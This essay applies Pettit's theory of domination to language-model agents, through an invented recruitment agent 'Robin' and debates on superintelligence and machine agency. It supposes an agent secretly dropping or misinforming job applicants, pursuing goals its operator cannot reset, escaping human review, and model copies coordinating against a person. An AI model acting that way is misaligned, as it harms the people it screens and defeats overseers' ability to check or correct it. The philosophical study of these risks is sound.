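# What would make AI agents candidates for dominating people

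## Domination, and what a language-model agent is

In republican political philosophy, a person is dominated when another agent has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, even if the agent never uses that power. The word comes from Rome, where *dominatio* meant the relationship between a master and a slave. Philosophers who revived the Roman idea in the 1990s, most prominently Philip Pettit, apply it to husbands, employers, corporations and states. AI systems can be tools of domination. When a company uses software to screen job applicants, for example, the company has power over the applicants and is the one dominating them. Software that acts over many steps with little supervision might itself dominate people.

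An AI agent is a *candidate dominator* if we should take seriously the claim that the agent itself, and not only the people who run it, dominates people. Four changes would support such a claim: lasting memory and goals, preferences that stay the same whatever character the system presents, freedom from human review, and control over jobs, credit or information. Why these four matter depends on what domination requires and how an AI agent works.

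### Power that nobody has to use

Pettit gave the standard definition of domination in 1997. As quoted in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020), it says that one party has dominating power over another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere "on an arbitrary basis" in "certain choices that the other is in a position to make".

The first condition requires only a capacity to interfere, so a person can be dominated without any actual interference. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, imagines a worker whose employer has the power to fire them for speaking out for or against the government, but lets them say whatever they like at election time. On Isaiah Berlin's account of liberty as non-interference, the worker is free because nobody has interfered. Pettit considers the worker unfree even so, because they speak only with the employer's permission and would have to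 stop if the employer's mood changed. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must also be no doorkeeper who could shut one of them at will.

To dominate people, an agent must already be able to interfere with them. A villain who owns a gun but left it at home has only a potential power over the people in the park. On Pettit's account, someone who carries a gun without knowing it does not dominate them either, because he cannot choose to use a power he is unaware of. Pettit also says that you are dominated when it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, but not when it is only possible *that* such an agent might one day appear. An AI system that could come to control lending in ten years is a reason to worry now, but it does not yet dominate any borrower.

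Critics find even this too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) includes Marilyn Friedman's objection that a devoted carer has the capacity to throw a patient down the stairs, yet it seems perverse to say that the carer therefore dominates the patient. Friedman would limit domination to actual or attempted arbitrary interference. The usual answer is that only the capacity to interfere without serious risk of penalty counts, so enforced laws against abuse reduce the carer's power even though the carer is still physically able to harm the patient. Friedman's amendment also has the awkward result that a wife who escapes her husband's anger only by constant flattery is not dominated, because he never has occasion to act. The capacity view handles her case better. It also implies that a clean record of past conduct is not enough to settle whether an AI agent dominates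 people.

### What counts as interference

Pettit's 2026 paper counts four things as interference: removing an option from someone's choice, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first three with a bicycle. If I run over your bicycle, I remove the option of riding it. If I slash a tyre, I replace that option with a worse one, riding after a repair. If you are easily cowed and I tell you that only idiots ride bicycles, I misrepresent the option.

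Removal need not involve force, since whoever sets an agenda can keep an option off it. Replacement usually works by attaching a penalty the person cares about to option X, which turns it into "X-minus". A reward the person can refuse does not replace X, because it adds "X-plus" and leaves X available. Misrepresentation includes lying about an option and manipulating how someone understands it. Much of this requires no physical force. A false sentence or a changed database entry is often enough, and software can produce either.

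### What makes power uncontrolled

The second condition in the 1997 definition, arbitrariness, has caused a good deal of confusion, and Pettit now prefers to speak of *uncontrolled* power. He means that the power is unchecked, however wisely its holder uses it. A kindly master may have an excellent reason for everything he does and still dominate the people under him. The word "arbitrary" obscures this because it suggests that the problem is capricious or unreasonable decisions.

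On this view, a check must come from outside whoever holds the power. A court or a reviewer who can overturn the decision counts, but the holder's good character or promise to be gentle does not. A rival offer can also be a check, because the threat of dismissal loses most of its force when a worker can easily get an equally good job elsewhere.

Republicans disagree about how much a check must achieve. Frank Lovett, in his earlier work, held that publicly known and reliably enforced rules are enough to prevent domination, even if the people under them had no say in writing them. He imagined a powerful group that agrees to have its privileges written down and applied by independent judges. In his view, the group would still be unjustly favoured, but its power would no longer be arbitrary. Pettit goes further and requires that the people subject to power have some control over it. Suppose a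 lender published the exact rule its software uses to turn people down, and always followed it. That might satisfy Lovett's early test, but it would not satisfy Pettit's if applicants could not contest the rule or its application. Pettit's standard is safer, because a rule the powerful write for their own benefit can be perfectly predictable and still leave everyone else just as exposed to their wishes. On this view, power is uncontrolled when neither the people subject to it nor institutions acting for them can check it.

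Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree. It varies with how easily an agent can bring itself to interfere, whether its power comes from a moment's luck or a lasting advantage, and how many obstacles it faces.

### Dominated choices and dominated people

If I can take the last seat in a café before you reach it, I have an uncontrolled power over one of your choices, but it is too minor to worry about. Republicans use the *basic liberties*, the choices that matter for living well in a given society, to explain when a *person* is dominated and not just a choice. Pettit's examples include speech, religion, association, movement, owning and trading property, and changing one's occupation or employer. Everyone must be able to exercise these liberties at the same time, so driving on whichever side of the road one likes is not among them. Law and custom define the basic liberties, so the list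 changes with technology and culture.

A person is free, on this account, when they have adequate security in these liberties, equally with others. Pettit's rule of thumb for "adequate" is the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to feel fear or deference because of someone's power to interfere. The worker whose employer tolerates their opinions fails this test. Because speech is a basic liberty, the employer's power over it makes the worker a dominated person, not merely someone with one dominated choice. Jobs, credit and information appear among the four changes because they also involve basic liberties. Pettit counts communicating, getting access to material resources and entering contracts among these liberties, and a system that decides who gets a loan or who hears what has power over all of them.

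### Only agents dominate

On the standard republican view, domination is a relation between agents. Bad weather can ruin someone's life without dominating them, because the victim does not depend on anyone's will. The dominator may be one person or an organised group such as a company or a state. Some philosophers hold that social structures can dominate too, but Pettit and Lovett treat structures as the source of particular agents' power.

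On Pettit's undemanding 2026 definition, a system is an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal across a range of circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. He divides agents into those that make plans and those that take ready-made ones. A town council that works out how to reduce dangers to the public makes plans. The lifeguards it hires have a ready-made response for each of a few emergencies, and only need to recognise which one has arisen. Pettit says even the lifeguards could dominate people if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

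That definition does not mention a biological body or consciousness, and much software might seem to meet it, though Pettit's lifeguards are people and he does not discuss machines in the passage. Lovett sets a stricter condition, that a dominator must have a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. Whether any AI system has this ability, or could dominate anyone if it did, is disputed.

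### The parts of a language-model agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that continues or answers it. By itself, it can't open files or send email, and it keeps no record of earlier conversations. A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that provides these abilities. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" in carrying out a task, whereas an older kind of program would follow a fixed script.

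Engineers call the surrounding software the *harness*. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, describes the loop that it runs. Simplified a little, one turn goes like this:

1. The harness assembles a *prompt*, the text the model will receive. It contains standing instructions, any documents the task needs, and the history of the work so far, which the harness shortens if it has grown too long.
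2. The model returns text. Some of it may be a request to use a *tool*, such as a search engine, a calendar or a payments system.
3. The harness compares the request with its permissions. It may allow the action, block it, or wait for a person to approve it.
4. If the action goes ahead, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the history.
5. The loop begins again, until the model returns a final answer, the harness reaches a limit on the number of turns, or a person steps in.

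Anthropic gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. It reads each photograph, extracts the amount and the vendor, and submits the claim. The expenses system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it asks the user whether to fetch the company's expenses policy. The user agrees, and the agent reads the policy and continues. No programmer wrote these extra steps in advance. But the model's output affects the expenses system only when the harness acts on it, and people have decided what the harness permits.

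The harness also affects how capable the agent is. Liu recounts an early demonstration in which the score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a coding test rose from 48.1% to 95.1% when it worked in an iterative loop, beating the newer GPT-4 without a loop. Liu concludes that evaluators should test model and harness as a pair. An agent's power also depends on both. A model with no tools can at most misinform the person reading its answers, while the same model with write access to a payroll can stop someone's wages.

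The *persona* is the character that the model presents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its first and largest stage of training, on existing text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users meet. An operator's prompt can then have the Assistant play someone else, with a different name and manner. If this is right, a preference that shows up in conversation might belong to the character and disappear when the prompt changes.

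A *session* is one continuous run of an agent. During a session, the model works from a context window, the limited stretch of text it can take in at once. That context is lost when the session ends, so each new session starts "with no memory of what came before", as Anthropic's engineers put it in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*. Developers get round this by storing notes and logs outside the model. The hosted service described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* keeps a log of everything that has happened separate from the harness, so if the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event. Such an agent's continuity lies largely in files, and whoever controls the files can edit or delete them.

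An agent usually has a *developer*, which trains the model, and an *operator*, which deploys the agent. Sometimes they are the same company, but often they are not. For example, Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* mentions Trellix, a cybersecurity firm that uses Claude to investigate security issues, and Block, a financial services company whose agent lets non-technical staff query its data in ordinary language. The operator can even replace one developer's model with another's and keep the same instructions, tools and files, if the harness is built to allow it.

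### A staffing firm's agent

An invented case connects domination with language-model agents. A staffing firm fills office and warehouse jobs in a mid-sized city. It operates an agent built on a model rented from a developer. The prompt gives the agent a persona, "Robin, your recruitment coordinator", and the firm's hiring criteria. The agent's tools are the database of applications, the list of vacancies and an email account. For each vacancy, the agent opens a session, reads the applications, sends five names to the employer and writes to the other applicants. Then the session ends and its context is cleared.

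Dana, a payroll clerk, wants to leave her job, and changing employers is a basic liberty. Since an employer has to choose her, the option she has is to compete for a post. The agent could remove that option by leaving her application out of the ranking, replace it by making her candidacy conditional on an unpaid trial week, or misrepresent it by telling her that an open post has been filled. It could also warn her that applicants who query their ranking drop to the bottom of the list. Even if the agent does none of these things and puts her name forward every time, Dana is in the same position as the worker with the tolerant employer, unless something outside the arrangement protects her, such as a recruiter who rereads the rejected files or a second agency with the same vacancies.

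If most of the city's employers hire through this one firm and nobody reviews the agent's work, the firm has uncontrolled power over Dana's working life. It wrote the criteria, can change them at any time, and can switch the agent off. The agent, as described so far, starts each vacancy with an empty context and has no aim except the one in its prompt. On these facts, the firm dominates Dana and uses the agent to do it.

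## The case that AI cannot dominate, and what would defeat it

The verdict on the staffing firm depended on particular facts about its agent, such as its lack of lasting memory and of any aim beyond the one in its prompt. Those facts hardly matter if software is the wrong kind of thing to dominate anyone. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) defend this view of automated systems in *Rule by Automation*, and add that people who object to domination should want machines to take over many decisions that officials now make.

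### Rule by automation

Sparks and Jayaram start from a weakness in the rule of law, which is that someone has to decide which law covers a case and what it requires. For example, a law may let police search people on "reasonable suspicion". Even if every citizen had an equal say in adopting that law and can contest a search afterwards, the standard is vague and authorities will often defer to the officer's reading of it, so the person searched is still exposed to the officer's will. Pettit accepts such discretion if people can contest decisions, have good grounds for trusting officials, and share equally in control of laws based on reasons everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram doubt that these conditions are enough, and think they are hard to meet anyway.

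Their alternative is to let a machine apply the rule. A loan system, for example, can compare an applicant's details with a standard of creditworthiness and return an answer without anyone exercising judgement. They give three reasons why this reduces domination:

1. Automated systems have no will. They are not agents and have no intentions, so on Pettit's definition they cannot dominate.
2. They leave no room for discretion. A system that follows rules is consistent, and if the rules are public, people can plan around them.
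3. Nobody needs to curry favour with them. An applicant's fate cannot depend on a machine's mood or on how much deference they showed it.

Only the first premise implies that AI cannot dominate. The other two support a different conclusion, that people are better off under the machine than under the official it replaces. Sparks and Jayaram also accept that someone can use the machine to dominate people. If a bank designs its own lending algorithm and customers cannot contest the results, for example, the algorithm only carries out the bankers' will.

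They argue that nobody can sensibly blame or resent an automated process, but in a footnote they make one exception, for "highly advanced AI that has something equivalent to a will", a scenario they considered remote in 2022. So even for its defenders, the claim that AI cannot dominate holds only as long as AI has no will.

### What changes with a language model

The second premise depends entirely on fixed rules. Pettit's distinction between two kinds of state power helps to show why. A state has *discriminatory* power if it can deal with individuals as it likes, without treating like cases alike. It has *discretionary* power if it must apply its laws uniformly but can choose which laws to have. A loan formula takes discriminatory power away from the loan officer and leaves discretionary power with whoever writes the formula. The applicant gains from this, because nobody can now make an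 exception of her.

A language-model agent can bring discriminatory power back. Suppose the staffing firm tells Robin to pick "the five most suitable candidates". The phrase is as vague as "reasonable suspicion", and the model has to decide what it means each time. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, reports a common complaint that language models may respond inconsistently when the wording of a prompt changes. Two applicants with the same record could therefore get different results because they described it differently. Sparks and Jayaram define rule by automation as anything that reduces *human* discretion, whatever technology it uses. But a language model may only move discretion from a person to a machine, whereas a fixed formula reduces it altogether.

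The third premise partly holds. Flattery cannot affect a formula that takes in only income and repayment history, but Robin takes in whatever Dana writes. The tone of her letter may therefore change her ranking, and she has a reason to write in whatever way she thinks will please Robin. But unlike an official, who can hold a grudge for years, Robin starts each vacancy with an empty context, so offending it in March cannot hurt Dana's ranking in June.

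The first premise is hard to defend as a general truth about artificial things. Republicans already count companies and states as dominators, and neither is a natural person. In earlier work with Lovett, Pettit reserved the word "will" for agents that can act over an open range of circumstances, and denied it to teams that only have ready-made plans. A loan formula is like such a team. It cannot single Dana out unless its rules already contain a way to do so, just as drivers who jointly follow the rules of the road have no joint plan for attacking cyclists. A language-model agent can work out what to do in cases nobody listed, as the expenses agent did when the system rejected the hotel bill, so it could also work out a plan against one person.

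It would still need a reason to carry out the plan. Sparks and Jayaram say that an automated system never acts in bad faith because it has no other ends to serve. This is still true of Robin, whose only aim is the one in its prompt. So the first premise holds for some language-model agents, but it fails for an agent that has ends its operator did not supply and cannot easily take away.

Some republicans would reject the premise for another reason, because they deny that domination needs a will. Sparks and Jayaram discuss Gädeke's example of a mugger in the park of a sexist society, who could overpower any visitor but would face effective punishment only for attacking the men. Gädeke concludes that the women are dominated by the unequal standing their society gives them. On that view, hiring software could contribute to domination without having a will, but the dominator would be the social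 system, not the software.

### Kind masters

Robert Sparrow reached the opposite conclusion in 2023 about a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had remarked that such machines might, if we were lucky, "decide to keep us as pets", an idea that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak liked. According to Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, Sparrow's answer is that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. However friendly the machine was, it could still "eat" us if it wanted to. Sparrow does not think it would help if the machine consulted us first, because citizens' ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it, and he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence.

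The usual republican remedies might not work either. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that people can control unelected public bodies because they are still capable enough to monitor those bodies, contest their decisions and override them. If the gap in ability is itself the source of domination, redesigning the institution will not close it. The paper concludes that a superintelligent agent has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere simply because it is so much more capable than its overseers. But greater ability is not enough to establish this, since even a brilliant model has little power without tools. We also have to assume that the agent would find a way to extend its reach, as writers on superintelligence generally do.

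Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the superintelligence with God. A God with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as a friendly superintelligence could also interfere in anyone's choices. Sparrow's reasoning implies that God's goodness would not make us free, and we could neither remove God from power nor look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks this will surprise people who are drawn to Pettit's idea of freedom and also want God to exist.

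Sparrow and Luck also disagree about an AI built never to want to interfere. Sparrow says human freedom would require an AI that *could not* act against humanity's interests, and he doubts that anyone could build one. He also suspects that a machine with hardwired limits on its desires would not be an agent, and so could not dominate anyone. Luck replies that a machine that cannot want to be unfriendly might still be an agent. Most people are incapable of a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and they are agents. Philosophers of religion also do not usually deny that God is an agent just because a perfectly good God could not form any immoral desire.

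Luck is right about agency, but whether the hardwired machine dominates anyone still depends on who maintains the limit. If the machine's restraint is just its settled character, it is like a kindly master's good nature, which republicans do not accept as a check. If a company installed the restraint and can remove it, people depend on the company's will. Only a limit that the people affected, or institutions acting for them, can keep in place would count as an external check. The same reasoning applies to much weaker systems. A developer that trains a model to be considerate gives people a good reason to use it but does not protect them from domination.

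Luck concludes that we should sometimes accept domination. Luck imagines a future in which humans, corrupted by luxury, set out to attack any alien civilisation that might develop a superintelligence. If their own AI can act against human interests, it stops them; otherwise they go on to destroy or dominate all sentient life. Luck prefers the future in which the AI stops them, and says we should want to be *optimally* free, which means as free as we can be while something can still interfere for the right reasons. Luck's everyday example is parents. Anca Gheaus argues that parents should be able to dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power would deprive children of care and intimacy. Luck admits that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator. But Luck never denies that it would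 be a dominator, and disagrees with Sparrow about how bad that would be.

### The test

Sparks and Jayaram argue that automated systems do not dominate people because they have no will. Sparrow argues that a machine with a will would dominate people if it had power over everyone's lives and nobody could check it. Most language-model agents fall between these cases. Such an agent can dominate people only if it has a will, its power is uncontrolled, and that power extends to their basic liberties. Each of the four features is evidence for one of these conditions.

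| Feature | Condition it bears on | Necessary? | Sufficient alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory and goals | The agent has a will | This or stable preferences, for domination that lasts | No |
| Preferences that hold across personas | The agent has a will | This or lasting goals, for domination that lasts | No |
| Freedom from human review | Its power is uncontrolled | Yes, where the review is effective | No |
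| Control over jobs, credit or information | Its power covers basic liberties | No, but it is the likeliest route | No |

All four features are matters of degree, as domination itself is.

**The will.** List's account of free will gives a practical way to decide whether software has a will. He does not discuss domination, but his three conditions fit what republicans need:

- *Intentional agency*: the system acts towards goals, guided by states such as beliefs and desires.
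- *Alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

To apply them, List looks at whether we explain the system's behaviour better by treating it as an agent that makes choices. We could say that a thermostat "believes" the room is cold and "desires" that it be warmer, but a mechanical explanation is just as good and simpler. List therefore does not credit the thermostat with free will, and he treats a chess program that maps each position to one move in the same way. If a system is so complex that non-intentional explanations are impractical, he thinks we have good reason to regard it as making choices. He thinks a system could in principle make choices without being conscious, because choosing does not require subjective experience. Randomness in the software does not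 settle the matter either way, since the relevant alternatives are those open to the system as an agent, not those in its underlying calculations.

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher in Finland, applied these conditions to two language-model agents and found that both meet all three, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. One was Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and the other was a fictional killer drone, as Neuroscience News reports. Even so, an agent can make real choices in pursuit of somebody else's goal. Chai and Railton (2025, updated July 2026) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that humans still specify the goals of most AI agents, which are free to choose only sub-goals and plans.

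List's condition of causal control helps to separate the agent's ends from its operator's. In his sense, a mental state causes an action if the action would not have happened without it and would still have happened with it in similar circumstances. Suppose Robin drops every applicant who queries a ranking. If it stops when the firm deletes one line of the prompt, the firm's instruction made the difference. If it carries on after the firm rewrites the prompt, changes the persona and opens a new session, something in the model or in Robin's stored files made the difference. Lasting goals and stable preferences count towards a will because they would survive changes like these.

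A will need not last long to dominate someone. Pettit counts a mugger who takes advantage of a single opportunity as dominating the victim, and List compares an AI system waiting for its next prompt to a hibernating animal. In principle, then, an agent could dominate one person for a single session. To dominate a city's job-seekers for months, it would need ends that persist between sessions. Stored goals could provide these, as could preferences fixed by training, which reappear in every session even if the agent remembers nothing. Neither is sufficient, since an agent with a lasting goal of keeping a database tidy threatens nobody. But Sparrow's friendly machine has a will, and a steady preference for treating applicants well is as much evidence of one as a steady dislike of them.

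**Uncontrolled power.** If a recruiter rereads Robin's rejections and often reverses them, Robin has little power of its own. An agent's power is therefore uncontrolled only if it escapes effective review. Escaping review is not enough, because a thermostat does that without having power over anyone, and because other checks may remain, such as a second agency with the same vacancies. A formal review can also achieve little. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* makes this point about superintelligence, since it is unclear what contesting a decision would mean if the agent far outperforms the people contesting it. A tired clerk with ten minutes to review four hundred files has much the same difficulty with a far weaker system.

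**Choices that matter.** An agent could have power over someone's basic liberties without being a gatekeeper, for example if it held their private letters and could publish them. Software is more likely to gain such power through gatekeeping, because a changed database entry can make someone lose a job or a loan. But gatekeeping is not sufficient for domination, since a fixed credit formula can determine who gets a loan without having any will.

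### Knowing one's own power

An agent could have all four features and still not meet Pettit's definition if it didn't know it had the power, like the man who carries a gun without knowing it. Only the dominator has to know about the power, so an agent Dana had never heard of could dominate her. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that ignorance is hardly an external constraint, and that people are likely to discover what they can do. Pettit accepts the second point, but says it makes domination likely in the future without making it actual now.

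According to its prompt, Robin ranks applications and sends five names to the employer. A harness normally also describes each tool to the model, which could hardly request a tool without that information. The model could work out from this text that it can leave someone off the list, but receiving the text does not mean that it knows what the text implies. On List's account, a belief represents how things are and must help guide action. Whether language models have such states is largely an empirical matter. List cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that models had learned representations of space and time that held up when the wording of the prompt changed.

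So a prompt could supply the knowledge, provided the agent uses it. If the agent is told in its prompt that employers see only the five names, it should treat leaving someone off the list as a way to end their candidacy, even in situations the prompt does not mention. We could test this by changing that line of the prompt and seeing whether the agent's plans change. The prompt also has to be true, because an agent falsely told that it runs the payroll has no power over anyone's wages.

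An AI agent can't learn from a job description like "Rank the applications" that most of the city's employers use this firm, or that nobody rereads the rejected files. But Pettit's condition seems to require only that the agent knows it can interfere, not that it knows how badly the other person would suffer, so a mugger could meet it without knowing that his victim is carrying the rent money.

Under this condition, Robin might stop counting as a dominator if the firm deleted the description of its role but left its tools in place, even though Dana would be just as exposed as before. In practice the firm would have little reason to do this, because an agent needs to know what its tools do to use them well. The agent loses this knowledge when a session ends, but the prompt restores it at the start of the next one, before the agent can act again. The knowledge condition is probably the easiest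 of the conditions for domination for a language-model agent to meet.

### Does this make domination too common?

Philosophers use "cheap domination" for a theory that implies domination is almost everywhere. If domination were an unavoidable part of social life, it would make little sense to call it an injustice. In Keith Dowding's version of the problem, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some coalition of people could always stop you from doing what you want. If a merely possible coalition can dominate you, you are always dominated.

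Maas (2025), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that our basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems that cannot be held to account because regulation is ineffective, and concludes that AI dominates every citizen of a modern digital society. If the premises are true, somebody has uncontrolled power over choices that matter. But neither dependence nor poor regulation gives a system a will. When a system applies its owner's formula, the complaint should be against the owner, or against the state that failed to regulate it.

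Automated management is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Yanis Varoufakis, describes workplaces where algorithms assign work, generate efficiency standards, and can cut the hours of workers who miss those standards or even dismiss them. The workers usually have no way to contest this. The power is uncontrolled and livelihoods depend on it, so whether the algorithm dominates the workers depends on whether it has a will. If the company's goal of reducing idle time explains what happens as well as any appeal to the software's choices, the company dominates the workers. The test would identify the algorithm as a dominator only if it pursued a goal that the company had not set and could not simply reset. Most software now in use would fail that test, so the test does not make it too easy to count as a dominator.

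Dowding's problem also arises for copies of a model. One model may run in a million sessions at once, and its copies could possibly combine against someone. Republicans reply that a merely possible team does not dominate, but a latent team can, where a latent team is one whose members have already solved the problem of acting together or are just about to. Students who could drive out their professor if they all rose at once are only a possible team, because no student has reason to expect the others to join in. The diners in an expensive restaurant are a latent team against a homeless man, because any diner who tells him to leave can expect the others' support. Copies that work for different users and have no information about one another are at most a possible team. If they all had the same preference whatever persona they were playing, they might come closer to being a latent one, since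 each copy could predict what the others would do.

### Is machine agency a confusion?

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that it is incoherent to treat agency as a property an AI model has more or less of. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they say that agency is something people attribute to one another, and that these attributions vary with the observer and the setting. They would rather study when people start to treat a system as an agent. They also suspect a motive behind talk of "increasingly agentic" AI, since the company that built a model may escape blame if the public believes the model acted.

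That suspicion is reasonable, but saying that an agent dominates people doesn't excuse the company that gave it power. Pettit notes that people can have grounds to complain of domination even when there is no offender to blame, because the state may be able to put things right. List thinks that an AI system could make choices and still lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires. A firm that subjects job-seekers to the will of an agent nobody controls bears more responsibility than one that screens them with a published formula.

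Timaite and Castelle's claim about attribution has an odd result when applied to domination. They cite a study in which some people saw a chatbot as having agency and others did not. Suppose Dana thinks of Robin as someone, while the next applicant thinks of it as a web form. If attribution settled the matter, Robin could dominate Dana but not the other applicant, although it could drop either of them from the list. On Pettit's account, people can be dominated without realising it, so their beliefs about the system cannot decide whether it dominates them.

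Chai and Railton offer a less mysterious way to talk about agency, as a profile of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

1. representing its surroundings and the actions open to it
2. having goals
3. working out how well each action would serve them
4. choosing on that basis
5. planning over time and monitoring its own progress
6. learning when things turn out differently from what it expected
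7. doing all this without outside control

Chai and Railton see no harm in calling a sponge larva or a robotic vacuum cleaner an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind. The larva can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to settle, but it cannot plan. The vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and start itself when dust builds up.

Timaite and Castelle could reply that seven scales are no better than one if they all measure the system in isolation. They would have a point if the test for domination considered only the system's will, but it also considers the system's surroundings. The same model, with the same seven capacities, might dominate people in a city with one staffing agency and no reviewer, but have no such power in a city with five agencies and a working appeals process.

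## Separating the agent's power from its developer's and operator's

The name "Robin" could refer to at least four things: the model that the staffing firm rents, the recruitment coordinator described in the prompt, the single run that ranks today's applicants, or the whole arrangement of model, harness, files and email account. An assessor has to choose between them before asking whether Robin has a will or whether anyone can check its power. Otherwise, the assessor may use evidence about one to judge another. For example, a laboratory finding that the model has steady preferences about people would not show that Robin dominates Dana, because the model in the laboratory had no power over her applications.

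The assessor then has to separate the agent's share of the power from the developer's and the firm's. Robin may appear to be making a choice when it is following the firm's instruction or a habit that the developer deliberately trained into the model.

### The model and the running copy

A trained model is a mathematical function, defined by its design and by billions of numbers, called weights, that training sets. It is the most durable of the four candidates, since any preference in the weights is present in every session. But the philosopher David Chalmers denies that the model is what we talk to, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives three of his reasons. A model is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits all its behavior.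 The third reason matters most for domination, because a will needs reasonably coherent ends. That reason would no longer hold if developers trained a model so thoroughly that it showed the same character in every context.

The hardware is a worse candidate because successive turns of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and one chip can serve many conversations at once.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to a "quasi-agent", something we can interpret as having beliefs and desires whether or not it really has them. He describes it as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which the shopper can treat as a single thing even though machines around the world maintain it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers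 on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on mechanics and leaves out experience. That objection is fair if the question is whether anyone is there to suffer, but it matters less here because List's conditions for making choices do not include consciousness.

Chalmers thinks the same entity continues when a service switches models in the middle of a conversation, because the new model takes over the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin think a new entity begins. As a model writes, it stores internal results for each piece of text (a word or part of a word) and uses them later. In Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, predicting the 101st piece draws on 64,000 links to the results stored for earlier pieces. Some of the information these links carry resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active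 before the line began and steered the words towards it. A second model taking over halfway through the line would receive the words already written but not the plan, and might end with "habit" instead.

The same thing could happen at the staffing firm. Suppose Robin decides to keep Dana off the list, and the harness then moves the job to a cheaper model. If the plan existed only in the first model's internal states, it is lost, even though the log continues without a break. If Robin had written the plan in a file, the second model could continue with it.

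### The character and whatever is behind it

Robin's ends might instead belong to the character. In 2023, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues gave an influential early version of this idea. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarises it as the view that a language model in conversation is role-playing an agent specified by the prompt, and that much of its apparent pursuit of goals comes from the role-play. One could conclude that there is nobody to accuse of domination, on the grounds that the model has no ends of its own and the characters are too numerous and short-lived to count as individuals.

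Later work gives one character, the developer's Assistant, a more secure position. Marks and colleagues ask whether this Assistant is the "locus of agency", meaning the place where preferences about the future and reasoning about consequences originate. They describe a range of answers:

- On the *operating system* view, the model is a neutral engine that simulates the Assistant, and any goals belong to the Assistant.
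- On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.
- On the *router* view, the model has a crude mechanism for choosing which character to present. Training for user engagement, for example, might teach it to switch characters until one holds the user's attention, even if none of them wants attention.

The evidence is inconclusive. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued them as if they were part of a programming file. Marks and colleagues count this against the strongest shoggoth views, because no hidden agent seemed to be pursuing a goal once the Assistant was absent. But they also found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was made to write the *user's* side of a conversation, it tended to predict coin-flip results that would give the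 Assistant a task the Assistant preferred. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* adds that longer and more intensive training after the first stage may make models less persona-like.

Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a *persona*, a stable profile of values and traits that shapes behaviour across unrelated topics, from a *role*, a shallower performance on top of it. For example, the helpful Assistant still refuses harmful requests when asked to play Voldemort. "Robin, your recruitment coordinator" is probably a role. The firm wrote the name and the job title, but most of the underlying values come from the developer's training.

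It is still uncertain how far personas are stable, separate things. Beckmann and Butlin rely heavily on one study of 275 roles in three open models, which found that a few dimensions captured most of the differences between roles. They also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They altered only the stored internal traces of the model's earlier replies, then asked the altered and unaltered copies ten times each who they were. The unaltered copy called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered copy called itself a "language model" every time. So a persona persists through a conversation partly because the running copy keeps drawing on the stored traces of its earlier replies.

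They end up with three candidates for a mind: the running copy, the stretch of a running copy in which one persona is active, and the persona as it exists across every copy of a model. For job-seekers, the choice affects how many dominators there might be. If the will belongs to the running copy, each vacancy gets a new dominator, which disappears when the session ends. If it belongs to the persona across all copies, a single will might be ranking applicants for hundreds of firms in different cities. The usual objection to treating the persona as one mind is that the copies share no memories and may hold contradictory beliefs, which makes them look more like very similar people than one person. Even so, the copies could be worrying if they are similar and have power over the same choices.

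### Why to judge the deployed system

Each of these three candidates lacks something that domination requires. The model and the persona may have lasting goals, but they have no power until someone connects them to tools. The running copy has tools, but only until the session ends. The deployed system combines the goals with the tools to pursue them, and it can last for months. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) likewise describes a language-model agent in terms of its prompt, records and surrounding software as well as its model.

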